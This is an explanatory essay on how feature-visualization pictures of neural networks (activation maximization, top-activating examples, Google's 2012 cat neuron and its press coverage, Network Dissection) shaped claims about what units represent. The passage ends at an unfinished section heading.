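# How pictures of neural networks shaped beliefs about what the networks represent

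## Units, features and two ways to picture them

Researchers often make pictures to find out what the parts of an artificial neural network respond to. For a network that classifies photographs, the picture may be a strip of other photographs, or an image that a program has computed from random noise. For a language model, it is usually a page of text excerpts. Researchers have made such pictures since at least 2009, and the pictures have also appeared in the press and in art. Viewers have drawn conclusions from them about what networks learn, for example that a network contains a detector for dogs' heads or for curves. How well a picture supports such a conclusion depends on what is meant by a few terms that writers in the field use loosely.

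### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier takes in a photograph and gives a score for each category on a fixed list. AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, is a convenient example because so many people have studied its parts. Its first layer slides 96 small templates, called filters, across an input grid of 224 by 224 pixels. Each filter is a block of weights 11 pixels on a side. The network multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products, so the sum is large where the patch of image resembles the filter. It then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the calculation. The second layer applies its own filters to the outputs of the first, and so on through five of these convolutional layers. After some of them, a pooling step keeps only the strongest response in each small neighborhood. Three more layers, in which every unit takes input from the whole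 layer below, turn the result into 1,000 class scores, and a final formula converts the scores into probabilities.

Training sets the weights. A program repeatedly feeds in labeled photographs, more than a million in AlexNet's case, and adjusts every weight slightly so that the right category scores higher. Nobody specifies what the middle of the network should respond to.

A unit is one artificial neuron or one channel of a convolutional layer. A channel is one filter together with all the positions where the network applies it. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. A channel outputs a grid of numbers, which researchers usually reduce to their average or maximum. AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels, and each of the next two layers has 4,096 units.

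A feature is a property of the input that researchers think a network represents, such as a curve, the color red or a dog's snout. The network may represent it with a single unit or with a direction, a particular mixture of the activations of many units. Units are countable parts of the network, while features are hypotheses about what the units or mixtures stand for. Researchers do not always distinguish the two. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, use "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study of a small language model, reserve "feature" for directions and take no position on whether models are composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality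 is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, define a feature purely geometrically and leave whether it means anything to a person to be settled by further evidence.

### Why researchers wanted pictures

Anyone who has a trained network can read every weight in it, but millions of weights convey nothing to a reader. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) recounts that people have long called neural networks black boxes for this reason.

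The first layer was an exception. Its weights multiply pixels directly, so one can print a filter as a small image. Such displays were common by 2009, when Erhan, Bengio and colleagues wrote *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. The filters often looked like edges in networks trained on patches of natural photographs, and like pen strokes in networks trained on handwritten digits. In higher layers, the weights multiply the outputs of other units, so one can't print them as directly. Erhan and colleagues wanted a similar display for any unit in any layer.

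In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. Nguyen and colleagues describe searching for a unit's preferred input as the same method applied to machines. A more contentious idea from neuroscience is the "gnostic cell", a neuron that fires only for one very specific concept, such as one's grandmother. A viewer with that idea in mind will readily interpret a picture of a unit as evidence of a dog cell or a lighthouse cell.

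### Selecting and synthesizing

The simpler way to picture a unit is to run a large collection of images through the network and look at those that activate the unit most strongly. These are the unit's top-activating examples, and nine is a common number to show. Their great advantage is that they are real inputs, but a photograph contains many things at once. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a bird on a branch activates a unit, the viewer cannot tell whether the bird or the branch was responsible. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) gives a real case from InceptionV1, a classifier also known as GoogLeNet. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of its units show clocks, so a viewer could easily take the unit for a clock detector, but the paper's experiments indicate that it responds to curves.

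Top-activating examples also show only the top of a unit's activation range. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) removed each channel of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, one at a time and measured the effect on the network's performance for each of 50,000 images. The 15 images that activated a channel most strongly accounted on average for 0.258% of its total effect. That is about nine times what 15 images would contribute if all images counted equally, but more than 99% of the effect still came from other images. Images lower in the ranking can also differ in kind. One ResNet-50 unit responds most strongly to snow and skiing scenes and less strongly to dog-like animals, which would not appear among its top nine images.

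For some other units, the images that activate them most strongly are a fair guide to the rest, though one has to check the weaker activations to know. The curve unit fires strongly in only a tiny fraction of cases, but when Cammarata and colleagues weighted images by how strongly they activated it, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total.

The other way to picture a unit is to synthesize an input that strongly activates it. A program starts from random noise, calculates whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the unit's activation, and changes each pixel slightly in the direction that would. It repeats this step many times while keeping the network's weights fixed. Erhan and colleagues named the technique activation maximization. They started from the selection method and reasoned that the search for such an input didn't need to be limited to images already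 collected.

*Feature Visualization* (2017) argues that optimization is useful because it separates what makes a unit fire from what merely tends to appear alongside the cause in photographs. The images synthesized for the curve unit support this, since they show curves.

But the basic procedure doesn't restrict the result to images the network would ever encounter. Erhan and colleagues let pixel values go outside the range of their data, and got worse results with handwritten digits when they kept the values within it. With later classifiers, the result is often fine-grained noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that a version of AlexNet classifies as a bell pepper but that looks like nothing recognizable. Researchers therefore add regularizers, which are penalties or constraints that steer the optimization toward images people can recognize. This constrained version is usually called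 feature visualization.

Even a recognizable artificial input can produce extreme activations. Cammarata and colleagues used a program to draw simple curves, which activated some curve units as high as 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. They themselves raise the concern that a unit might behave quite differently at ordinary levels of activation.

A single synthesized image can also make a unit seem more specific than it is. *Feature Visualization* gives an example from GoogLeNet. Optimizing an image for one unit produced two eyes and downward-curving edges, from which a viewer might infer that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. When the optimization also rewarded several images for differing from one another, some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upward. The unit seemed to respond mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit broadly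 confirmed this, including one of a spoon similar in texture and color to a dog's coat.

### Four claims behind one picture

"This unit detects dogs" can mean several things, and a picture may lead a viewer to accept all of them together:

1. Some input drives the unit strongly.
2. The unit is selective for the concept: it rarely responds to inputs outside it.
3. The unit is sensitive to the concept: it reliably responds to inputs that contain it.
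4. The network uses the unit in producing its output.

Bricken and colleagues draw similar distinctions. For the features they study in most detail, they try to establish selectivity (which they call specificity), sensitivity and appropriate downstream effects, with separate evidence for each.

Both kinds of picture show inputs that strongly activate the unit. Top-activating examples also give a little evidence about selectivity, but only at the highest activations. Neither kind tests sensitivity, because both are made by starting from the unit and finding inputs that activate it. Measuring sensitivity requires starting from the concept, gathering inputs that contain it and counting how many activate the unit. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) does this for language models. Another model writes new texts similar to those that activated a feature, and the score is the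 share of the new texts that also activate it.

Use is a different claim from selectivity or sensitivity, which are associations between a concept and an activation. Joshi and colleagues insist that evidence of association does not justify a claim about what would happen if the activation changed. Testing such a claim requires changing the activation, usually by ablation, in which researchers set a unit to zero and see what happens to the output. An optimized image can't replace this experiment because it shows what causes the unit to fire, but not whether the firing has any effect.

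### An invented dog unit

Suppose a researcher has a classifier and 100,000 photographs, of which 10,000 show a dog. One unit's activation on these photographs ranges from 0 to 50. The researcher looks at the nine photographs that activate the unit most. All nine show dogs and produce activations above 45. The researcher then synthesizes an image that drives the unit to 120, using a model of natural photographs to keep the result realistic. The image shows a shaggy animal with a muzzle and two dark eyes. "Dog detector" seems the natural label for the unit.

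Now the researcher counts the unit as on whenever its activation passes 10, and goes through the whole collection.

| | Unit on | Unit off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with a dog | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| Photographs without a dog | 18,000 | 72,000 | 90,000 |

The unit responds to shaggy texture, in rugs, sheep and woolen coats as much as in dogs. It is not selective for dogs, since it comes on for one in five photographs without a dog, and six in seven of the 21,000 photographs that turn it on have no dog in them. It is not sensitive to dogs either, since it stays off for 70% of them, including greyhounds. Dogs fill the top of the ranking because certain breeds are the shaggiest things in this collection. The muzzle and eyes in the synthesized image came from the model of natural photographs, where a shaggy coat usually appears with a face.

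Finally, the researcher sets the unit to zero and runs everything again. The network correctly classifies the same 8,000 of the 10,000 dogs by breed as before, and no class score changes by more than 0.001. The unit's activation has almost no effect on the output because its weights to the next layer are all close to zero. A unit for which all four claims were true could have produced the same two pictures.

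Real units come close to this one. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, describe an AlexNet unit for which 59 of the 60 most activating photographs show monarch butterflies. It counts as a butterfly detector under a criterion that other researchers had proposed, which requires more than three-quarters of the top 60 to match. But the collection held 1,241 photographs of monarchs, so a threshold that admits only the top 60 catches about 5% of them, and the unit's activation was exactly zero for 72 of them. The threshold that best separates monarchs from everything else is looser, and nearly all the photographs above it show something other than monarchs. The study also describes a unit whose synthesized images people labeled "dogs". The photograph that activated it most was of a flat-coated retriever, but "monitor" scored highest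 in a comparison of average activations across categories.

In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested labels for sensitivity. They derived candidate labels from a unit's top-activating images, had an image generator produce new pictures of each label, and measured how often those pictures activated the unit. For one unit in a small classifier, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" both seemed reasonable labels for the top images. New pictures of small round beards activated the unit at a rate of 0.26, while new pictures of curly dense coats activated it at a rate of 0.98.

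The evidence supports the pictures better on the question of whether a network uses a unit. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) took a version of AlexNet that sorts scenes into 365 categories and removed a unit whose top-activating photographs showed beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms, so the network did use the unit, and for roughly what the picture suggested. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that removing a unit from a trained network can show whether the network relies on it now, but not whether the network needed to learn such a unit.

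In language models, the link between association and use is looser. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested features that had been found in small language models with a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few learned features. Each feature's activations were strongly associated with a particular next word. If the language model used the feature to predict that word, subtracting the feature should have harmed that prediction more than others. This happened for 45% of the features, compared with 0.5% of matched controls. A strong association was therefore some evidence that the model used a feature, but not reliable evidence.

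## 2009–2012: activation maximization and Google's cat

### The method and its first tests

The networks on which Erhan and colleagues first tried activation maximization were small. They had three layers of units and learned without labels from tiny gray images. Some were denoising autoencoders, which learn to restore images that the researchers have deliberately corrupted. Others were deep belief nets, which can also generate new images. Erhan and colleagues treated the picture of a unit as the solution to an optimization problem. Write h(x) for the unit's activation when the input is the image x, and hold the network's weights fixed. The picture is then

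x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here the norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is a fixed number. The image x* gives the highest activation of all images with norm ρ. The norm has to be fixed because otherwise one could often raise the activation without limit by multiplying every pixel by larger and larger numbers.

In the first layer, a formula gives the image that most activates a unit. Among images of norm ρ, the sum of the pixels times the weights w is largest at x* = ρw/‖w‖. This is the filter itself at a different contrast, so the method agrees with the displays that researchers were already printing. Higher layers have no such formula, so Erhan and colleagues searched for the image by gradient ascent. They started from random noise and repeatedly changed the pixels a little in the direction that raised the activation. After each change they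 rescaled the image to the average norm of the images in the dataset, and they stopped when the activation hardly rose any more.

This procedure climbs to a nearby peak and stops, even if there is a higher one elsewhere. Erhan and colleagues therefore ran it from nine random starts for each unit and kept the image that activated the unit most. They did this for networks trained on 2.5 million images of handwritten digits (28 by 28 pixels) and for others trained on 100,000 patches of natural photographs (12 by 12 pixels).

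Most of the starting points led to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. This surprised the researchers, since a third-layer unit's activation is a complicated function of the pixels and could easily have many separate peaks. They wrote that either they were "consistently lucky" or the units in these networks tend to have one dominant peak. A single image can characterize a unit with one peak but leaves something out if there are several.

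Some of the third-layer pictures from the digit networks looked like distorted digits. In the networks trained on photographs, some higher units seemed to detect corners or gratings. Erhan and colleagues also fed each pattern back into the network and recorded how strongly every unit responded. The patterns were mostly specific to the units they were computed for, so the units were not all responding to much the same thing. But the test compared synthesized patterns only with one another, so it doesn't show how often a unit would respond to the wrong digit.

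Erhan and colleagues had two other ways of picturing a unit. One was to combine the filters of the layer below, weighted by their connections to the unit. The other, available only for deep belief nets, was to force the unit on and let the model generate images. These images tended to look like whole digits, while activation maximization produced sharper images that looked more like parts of digits. The researchers acknowledged that they had no objective measure for comparing the methods, and favored activation maximization because its results looked more interesting. They also wrote that their results "confirm the intuitions that we had" about higher layers combining simple features into more complicated ones. The pictures fit that idea, but the researchers judged by eye whether a pattern looked like a combination of simpler ones, and they had expected to see such combinations.

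They reported that when they enlarged the photographic patches from 12 to 20 pixels on a side, runs from different starting points no longer converged on a single pattern. They suspected that the method had worked because digits and tiny patches are simple data, and thought it might be unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a higher-layer unit as images grew. They still had some hope for convolutional networks.

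### A search for grandmother neurons

Three years later, researchers at Google and Stanford used activation maximization on a far larger network. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The frames were color images of 200 by 200 pixels, a hundred times as many pixels as in the patches that had caused trouble in 2009. The researchers trained a network with a billion connections on these frames for three days, using 1,000 computers with 16,000 processor cores in total.

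The network was an autoencoder, trained without labels. Training adjusted its weights so that it could reconstruct each frame from its own activations, while a penalty kept most of those activations small. Le and colleagues called it a sparse autoencoder. Researchers now apply sparse autoencoders to language models, but those autoencoders reconstruct another network's activations instead of images.

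Le and colleagues took their inspiration from the "grandmother neuron", another name for the gnostic cell. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the name to a tall tale that the neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin told his students around 1969. In the story, a surgeon in the Urals finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, and removes them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel. Portnoy can still remember the dress his mother wore and the blintzes she cooked, but not her. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same idea in 1967, calling the cells gnostic neurons.

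The rival view is ensemble coding, in which a pattern of activity across many neurons represents the grandmother. Gross and his colleagues had found neurons in monkeys that fired selectively for faces or hands. But he points out that most face cells fail the strict test, because even the most selective ones usually respond at least weakly to a variety of faces. Researchers recording from human patients later found neurons that responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston. They wrote in Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* that they had "unwittingly revived the debate".

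Le and colleagues asked whether a neuron this specific could arise from unlabeled images alone. They were not trying to settle how the brain works, but they reasoned that if such a neuron could arise this way, a baby might in principle learn to group faces together just from seeing many of them, without teaching or reward. A neuron for faces in general would still be much less specific than one for a particular grandmother.

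### How good the neurons were

To look for a face neuron, Le and colleagues assembled 37,000 test images. Of these, 13,026 were faces from a standard collection of photographs of people, and the rest were random pictures from ImageNet, a large set of labeled images. For each neuron, they set 20 evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation, and counted an image as a face if the neuron's activation exceeded the threshold. Each neuron's score was its accuracy at its best threshold, and the "face neuron" was the one with the highest score. They repeated the search with test sets for human bodies and cat faces. The network learned without labels, but the researchers used labels to find these neurons and set their thresholds.

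| Accuracy on the test set | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering no | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best neuron in the same network before training | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best neuron in the first layer | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Best of 100,000 linear filters | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best neuron in the trained network | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |

Some of the figures vary slightly within the paper, which gives the cat neuron's accuracy as both 74.8% and 74.6%.

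The first row shows why the accuracies are less impressive than they may sound. About 35% of the images in each test set showed a face or a cat, depending on the test, so a program that always answered no would be right 64.8% of the time. On the face test, that program would make 13,026 errors, one for every face, while the face neuron made about 6,770, roughly half as many. On the cat test, which had 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 other images, the program would make 10,000 errors and the cat neuron made about 7,160, a little over a quarter fewer.

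The untrained network is a good control for whether the scores were high only because the researchers picked the best of so many neurons. They searched it in the same way, and its best neuron barely beat always answering no. The linear filters were harder to beat. Each was an image from the training data that Le and colleagues used as a template, comparing it directly with the test images. The best template reached 74% on faces, more than half of the way from the 64.8% for always answering no to the neuron's 81.7%. On cats, templates did much worse relative to the neuron.

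Le and colleagues used a face detector to remove every training frame with a detected face, then trained the network again. The best neuron's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 72.5%, slightly below that of the best template. This is strong evidence that much of the original neuron's performance came from the unlabeled faces in the YouTube frames. But 72.5% is still well above 64.8%, which suggests that part of the performance had another source. The faces and the other images came from different collections, so a neuron could gain some accuracy from differences in framing or lighting. The detector may also have missed some faces. The paper reports no matching experiment for cats.

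Le and colleagues also tested the face neuron on ten face images that they shifted and rescaled, and on pictures of heads turning away from the camera. The neuron kept responding through a range of these changes, so it was not simply matching a template in a fixed position.

### What the pictures could confirm

Le and colleagues made both kinds of picture for the neurons they had found. They displayed the test images that activated each neuron most strongly (48 for the face neuron), and they used gradient ascent to compute an optimal image with its norm fixed at 1. The face neuron's optimal image looked like a face and the cat neuron's like a cat's face, blurred and gray but easy to recognize. They noted that top-activating examples may reflect noise and that optimization may get stuck at a local peak, and they presented the two methods as making up for each other's weaknesses. They wrote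 that the results "confirm that the tested neuron indeed learns the concept of faces", and they used the same verb for cats and bodies.

The pictures support the claim that some input of this kind strongly activates the neuron. The optimal image of the cat is fairly good evidence, because the procedure constrained only the image's norm and did not favor natural-looking images, so the cat's face must have come from what the network had learned. Pictures of later classifiers are harder to interpret because researchers added constraints to make the pictures recognizable, and these constraints contributed to how they looked.

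The top-activating examples add less evidence than they seem to. Le and colleagues had chosen the cat neuron because it separated cat faces from other images in the same test set, and more than a third of that set was cat faces. The images that activated the neuron most strongly were therefore very likely to be cats.

The evidence for the neuron's selectivity and sensitivity is its 74.8% accuracy, not the pictures. Very different neurons could have that accuracy. If all of the roughly 7,160 errors were missed cats, the neuron would detect only 28% of the cats but never respond to anything else. If all the errors were false alarms, it would detect every cat but also respond to 39% of the other images. The paper's histograms of activations suggest something in between, with cats tending toward higher values.

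If, for example, the neuron responded to 60% of the cat faces and 17% of the other images, its accuracy would almost exactly match the reported figure. About two-thirds of the test images above the threshold would then be cats. But cats made up about a third of the test set, a larger share than on YouTube. In a collection where only one image in a hundred shows a cat's face, cats would make up only about 3% of the images above the threshold.

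The pictures don't show whether the network used the cat neuron. Le and colleagues did show that what the network had learned was useful as a whole. They trained a network in the same way on ImageNet images as well as YouTube frames, added classifiers on top, and adjusted all the weights with labeled images so that it could sort ImageNet photographs into about 22,000 categories. It was 15.8% accurate, against 9.3% for the best earlier method, which is the paper's "70% relative improvement". However, the same architecture reached 13.6% without unsupervised training, so about two-thirds of the gain came without it. Le and colleagues did not remove the cat neuron to see what would change, so the result doesn't show whether that neuron contributed anything.

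"The concept of a cat" is a stronger description than any of these claims. The test set contained cat faces, so even a perfect score would not have shown whether the neuron responded to a cat seen from behind. From 2013 onward, researchers also disputed whether a single neuron is the right place to look for a concept at all. Gale and colleagues later found that a unit in AlexNet can have a readable synthesized image without being highly selective. They cite Le's work as a case where readable images were used to support claims about grandmother cells.

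### The cat in the newspapers

The New York Times published a story about the research online on June 25, 2012, and in print the next day. The picture in Markoff (2012), *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000*, had the caption "An image of a cat that a neural network taught itself to recognize." Markoff wrote that the Google brain had "assembled a dreamlike digital image of a cat" after being exposed to millions of images.

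A reader could easily take this to mean that the network had drawn the cat, perhaps as a kind of memory. The researchers had actually computed the image after training by optimizing the input to one neuron, which they had found with the help of 10,000 photographs of cat faces. *Google team* (Owano, 2012), a report on the science news site Phys.org, used almost the same words about a dreamlike image. Smithsonian magazine's *One Step Closer to a Brain* reported that the network "was able to create its own digital image of a cat's face."

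Jeff Dean, who led the project with Andrew Ng, told Markoff, "It basically invented the concept of a cat." He qualified this in his next sentence, "We probably have other ones that are side views of cats," which suggests that the neuron in the picture represented one view of a cat and that Dean expected other neurons to represent other views. Clark's Wired UK story, *Google's Artificial Brain Learns to Find Cat Videos*, quoted the first sentence but not the second, as did another Smithsonian item, *With No Human Supervision, 16,000 Computers Learn to Recognize Cats*.

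In an NPR interview, which the radio station WUOT published as *A Massive Google Network Learns To Identify — Cats* (2012), Ng said the researchers had asked themselves what was common on YouTube, thought of cats, and looked for a neuron that detected them. In Markoff's joke, by contrast, the network did what millions of people do on YouTube and looked for cats. But Ng himself, not just journalists, exaggerated how well the neuron detected cats. He told the interviewer that they had looked for a neuron that responded strongly "only to a picture of a cat", and that the one they found "consistently responds to pictures of cats". The neuron cannot have done both, because its accuracy was 74.8% at best. At each of the 20 thresholds, it missed many cats, responded to many other images, or did some of each.

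Dean and Ng (2012) also omitted the neuron's accuracy when they announced the work on Google's blog, in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.* They wrote that one neuron had learned to respond strongly to pictures of cats. Their caption was more exact than the newspaper's because it attributed the detection of cats to one of the network's neurons. For the ImageNet result, they reported the 70% relative improvement but not the 15.8% accuracy, though they did explain that the network had combined unlabeled images with a smaller set of labeled ones.

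Journalists then chose what to report. The Los Angeles Times' *Google's artificial brain watches YouTube, learns to see cats* called the improvement "a whopping 70% increase in accuracy", and the BBC's *Google computer works out how to spot cats* gave no accuracy figures. The table below compares some of the coverage with the paper.

| | Cat neuron's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering no | ImageNet result | Difference from real brains |
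|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and Ng | Omitted | Omitted | 70% relative improvement | Kept |
| Markoff | Omitted | Omitted | "Roughly doubling" | Kept |
| Clark | 74.8% | Omitted | 15.8%, and 70% improvement | Kept |
| Los Angeles Times | Omitted | Omitted | 70% increase | Kept |
| BBC | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Kept |
| Owano | Omitted | Omitted | 15.8%, and 70% improvement | Kept |
| WUOT | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |

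None of these accounts gave the 64.8% figure. Clark came closest to the paper, reporting the accuracy for faces, bodies and cats, but a reader who doesn't know about the 64.8% will probably compare 74.8% with 50%, or with nothing, and think the neuron was much better than it was. ImageNet accuracy increased from 9.3% to 15.8%, which is less than double, and the network misclassified about 84% of the images. The trade publication Datamation nevertheless reported that the network had taught itself to recognize cats "and 19,999 other items" with surprising accuracy, although the network had learned those categories from labels.

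The caution that did reach the public was about comparing the network to a brain. Markoff quoted Ng as saying it was "a loose and frankly awful analogy" to compare the network's parameters to synapses. Markoff also cited the paper's point that the human visual cortex has a million times as many neurons and synapses as the network. Owano repeated Ng's remark, and the BBC reported that the researchers were reluctant to speculate about how closely the system resembled biology.

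The grandmother neuron was still prominent in the coverage. Markoff wrote that the network "appeared to closely mirror" biologists' theories about individual neurons that detect significant objects, and the Taipei Times (2012) carried the same passage. Clark called the findings "remarkably similar" to the grandmother-cell theory. The similarity was much less of a coincidence than this implies, because Le and colleagues had started from the grandmother neuron, built their network partly on ideas about the visual cortex, and then searched it for the single neurons that best matched a category. Finding such neurons shows that training can produce them, but it is little evidence about whether brains contain them. Neuroscientists already disagreed about that, and Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, later used the grandmother cell as her example of a failed idea, one that popular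 science had repeatedly evoked.

Ng himself was not consistent about the comparison. In their blog post, he and Dean had invited readers to think of the network as a very small "newborn brain", and he talked to NPR about "a little simulated baby brain". The Los Angeles Times reported his similar analogy of an infant who watches nothing but YouTube for a week.

These articles show what journalists and researchers told the public, but not what readers came to believe. At least one columnist, Steve Mirsky, thought people were getting the wrong idea. In *YouTube Exposure Means Network Knows Cats*, published in Scientific American in October 2012, he mocked reports that the researchers had taught a computer to recognize cats, and quoted Ng's explanation that cats were just one thing they happened to look for. But his complaint was about the purpose of the research, and he didn't question how well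 the neuron recognized cats.

The story was no more modest four years later. *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016), a long New York Times history of Google's AI team, says the network "reached directly into the world and seized the idea for itself." The article compares the method behind the picture to an M.R.I. scan and describes the artificial neurons as collectively "voting" for a ghostly cat face, but Le and colleagues had computed the image for one neuron.

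But the same article also reports, as the 2012 coverage did not, that the network had picked out a pattern that looked like a cross between an ottoman and a goat. The 2012 paper shows optimal images for a face neuron, a cat neuron and a body neuron. The researchers found all three by starting from a familiar category and collecting photographs of it. They could not have found an ottoman-goat neuron with this method, because nobody would have thought to collect the photographs.

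## 2013–2018: whether single units are the right things to picture

Le and colleagues, in their search for a cat neuron, and Erhan and colleagues (2009), in their pictures made by activation maximization, both examined one unit at a time. This made sense if a single unit is a better place to look for a concept than an arbitrary mixture of units. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested that assumption in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and could see no difference between single units and arbitrary mixtures. Dumitru Erhan worked on both the 2009 and 2013 papers.

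### Random mixtures of units

Szegedy and colleagues wrote the usual search for a unit's top-activating example as

x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, for x in I

Here I is a set of real images that the network did not see in training, and φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations for the image x. The list eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else. The angle brackets mean that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which in this case leaves only the activation of unit i. The second search replaces eᵢ with v, a list of random numbers:

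x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), v⟩, for x in I

Suppose a layer has only two units and v is (0.6, −0.8). An image that activates the units at 10 and 2 scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 4.4, while one that activates them at 3 and 9 scores 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 9 = −5.4. In a real layer, v mixes hundreds or thousands of units, and there is no particular reason to expect training to have given this mixture a meaning.

The researchers ran both searches on a network trained on handwritten digits. The top images for one unit were 0s, 5s and 6s, which share a round stroke at the bottom. The top images for one random direction were all 2s, with a loop at the lower left. When they repeated the experiment on AlexNet, each set of top photographs seemed to belong together, whether it came from a unit or a random direction.

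Random directions in a layer's activation space, like single units, produce coherent rows of images, and there are far too many directions for each to represent its own concept. A coherent row is therefore weak evidence that a unit is special, though people had taken it to show that the unit represents whatever the images have in common. Random directions probably produce coherent rows because the layer as a whole places similar images close together, so the images furthest out in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that most of the meaning is in the whole space of activations, not in the individual units.

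However, they judged the rows by eye and did not measure how coherent the rows were. Some of their descriptions are also quite flexible, such as "sensitive to upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke". They compared only the images at the top of each ranking, and acknowledged that this did not explain how the layer behaves on other inputs.

### Scoring units against labeled images

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), from a group at MIT, replaced the viewer's judgment with a score. The group assembled a collection of images called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts ranging from colors and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most of the labels mark which pixels show the concept.

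For each channel, they found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. They then marked the regions of each image where the channel exceeded that level, and compared these regions with the labeled ones. The score for a channel and a concept is the "intersection over union":

IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one of the regions)

They summed each of these pixel counts over the whole dataset before dividing. A channel scores lower if it covers things other than the concept or misses parts of it, so the score reflects both selectivity and sensitivity.

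Bau and colleagues counted a channel as a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04, a lenient threshold. If the channel's regions and the labeled lamps each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels makes the channel a lamp detector. The researchers report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer paper on the same method, reports scores above 0.25 for bus and airplane detectors in newer networks. In the lamp example, such a score would take an overlap of more than 400 pixels.

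Human raters also checked the labels. They looked at 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of them. For units in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer that people had found interpretable, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer they accepted only 37%, compared with 82%. Since the raters saw only the most active regions, these results show how well the labels fit the pictures. The IoU is better evidence about the rest of the dataset.

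### Rotating the axes

Bau and colleagues could now compare units with random directions by counting. They used the 256 channels of the fifth convolutional layer in an AlexNet trained to recognize 205 kinds of scene. The layer's activations at one position in an image form a point in a space with 256 axes, one for each channel. The researchers rotated these axes at random, so that each new axis mixed all the channels, and scored the new axes against Broden.

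The rotation reduced the number of distinct concepts that matched at least one axis by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. If most directions corresponded to some concept, the rotation would have changed which concepts matched an axis but not how many. In the longer paper, the researchers repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the count fell in both.

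The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it exactly. The researchers retrained the layers above to check that a network could also learn from rotated activations. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original axes and to 51.7% with the rotated ones. So a network can classify scenes about equally well without units that match human concepts, but ordinary training had produced many more of these units than a random choice of axes would.

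One proposed reason is that a network treats its units differently from other directions. Each unit adds up its inputs and then applies an activation function, which typically replaces negative numbers with zero. Because the network applies this function to each unit separately, the unit axes are not interchangeable with others. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) supports this explanation. It describes networks with new activation functions that single out different axes. After training, the activations clustered around those axes instead of around the individual units.

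### Why both results can hold

Szegedy and colleagues looked at a few images at the top of each ranking, while Bau and colleagues scored regions across a whole dataset. A direction can do well on the first test and badly on the second. In the longer paper on Network Dissection, for example, the top images for one rotated direction look like a consistent set of heads, but the direction's IoU is lower than that of the best single unit for heads.

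A fifth of the original count remains after the 80% drop, so some random directions do match concepts. *Feature Visualization* describes its authors' experience as broadly consistent with both results. Random directions often seemed interpretable to them, but less often than units did. Together, the studies suggest that units are better places to look for concepts than random directions, but that a coherent row of images is still poor evidence of having found one.

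Random directions are a weak comparison, however. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) used Broden to train, for each concept, a weighted combination of all the channels in a layer to recognize or outline it. These combinations did better on average than the best single channel, and up to four times as well for some colors. For detecting whether an image contained a concept, performance on most kinds of concept kept improving until the combination had about 50 channels, though about 15 were enough for scenes. Many channels also contributed to several concepts. Fong and Vedaldi had expected some sharing, because a layer usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts in a complicated scene.

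Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, likewise found directions that were more interpretable than the units, by clustering a layer's activations. Their main measure was how similar a direction's top five images were to one another, and the random-direction result had weakened that kind of evidence. But they also had a program predict which of two images would activate a direction more. Its predictions were more accurate for the new directions than for the units, even with less extreme images.

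### Removing the units with clear preferences

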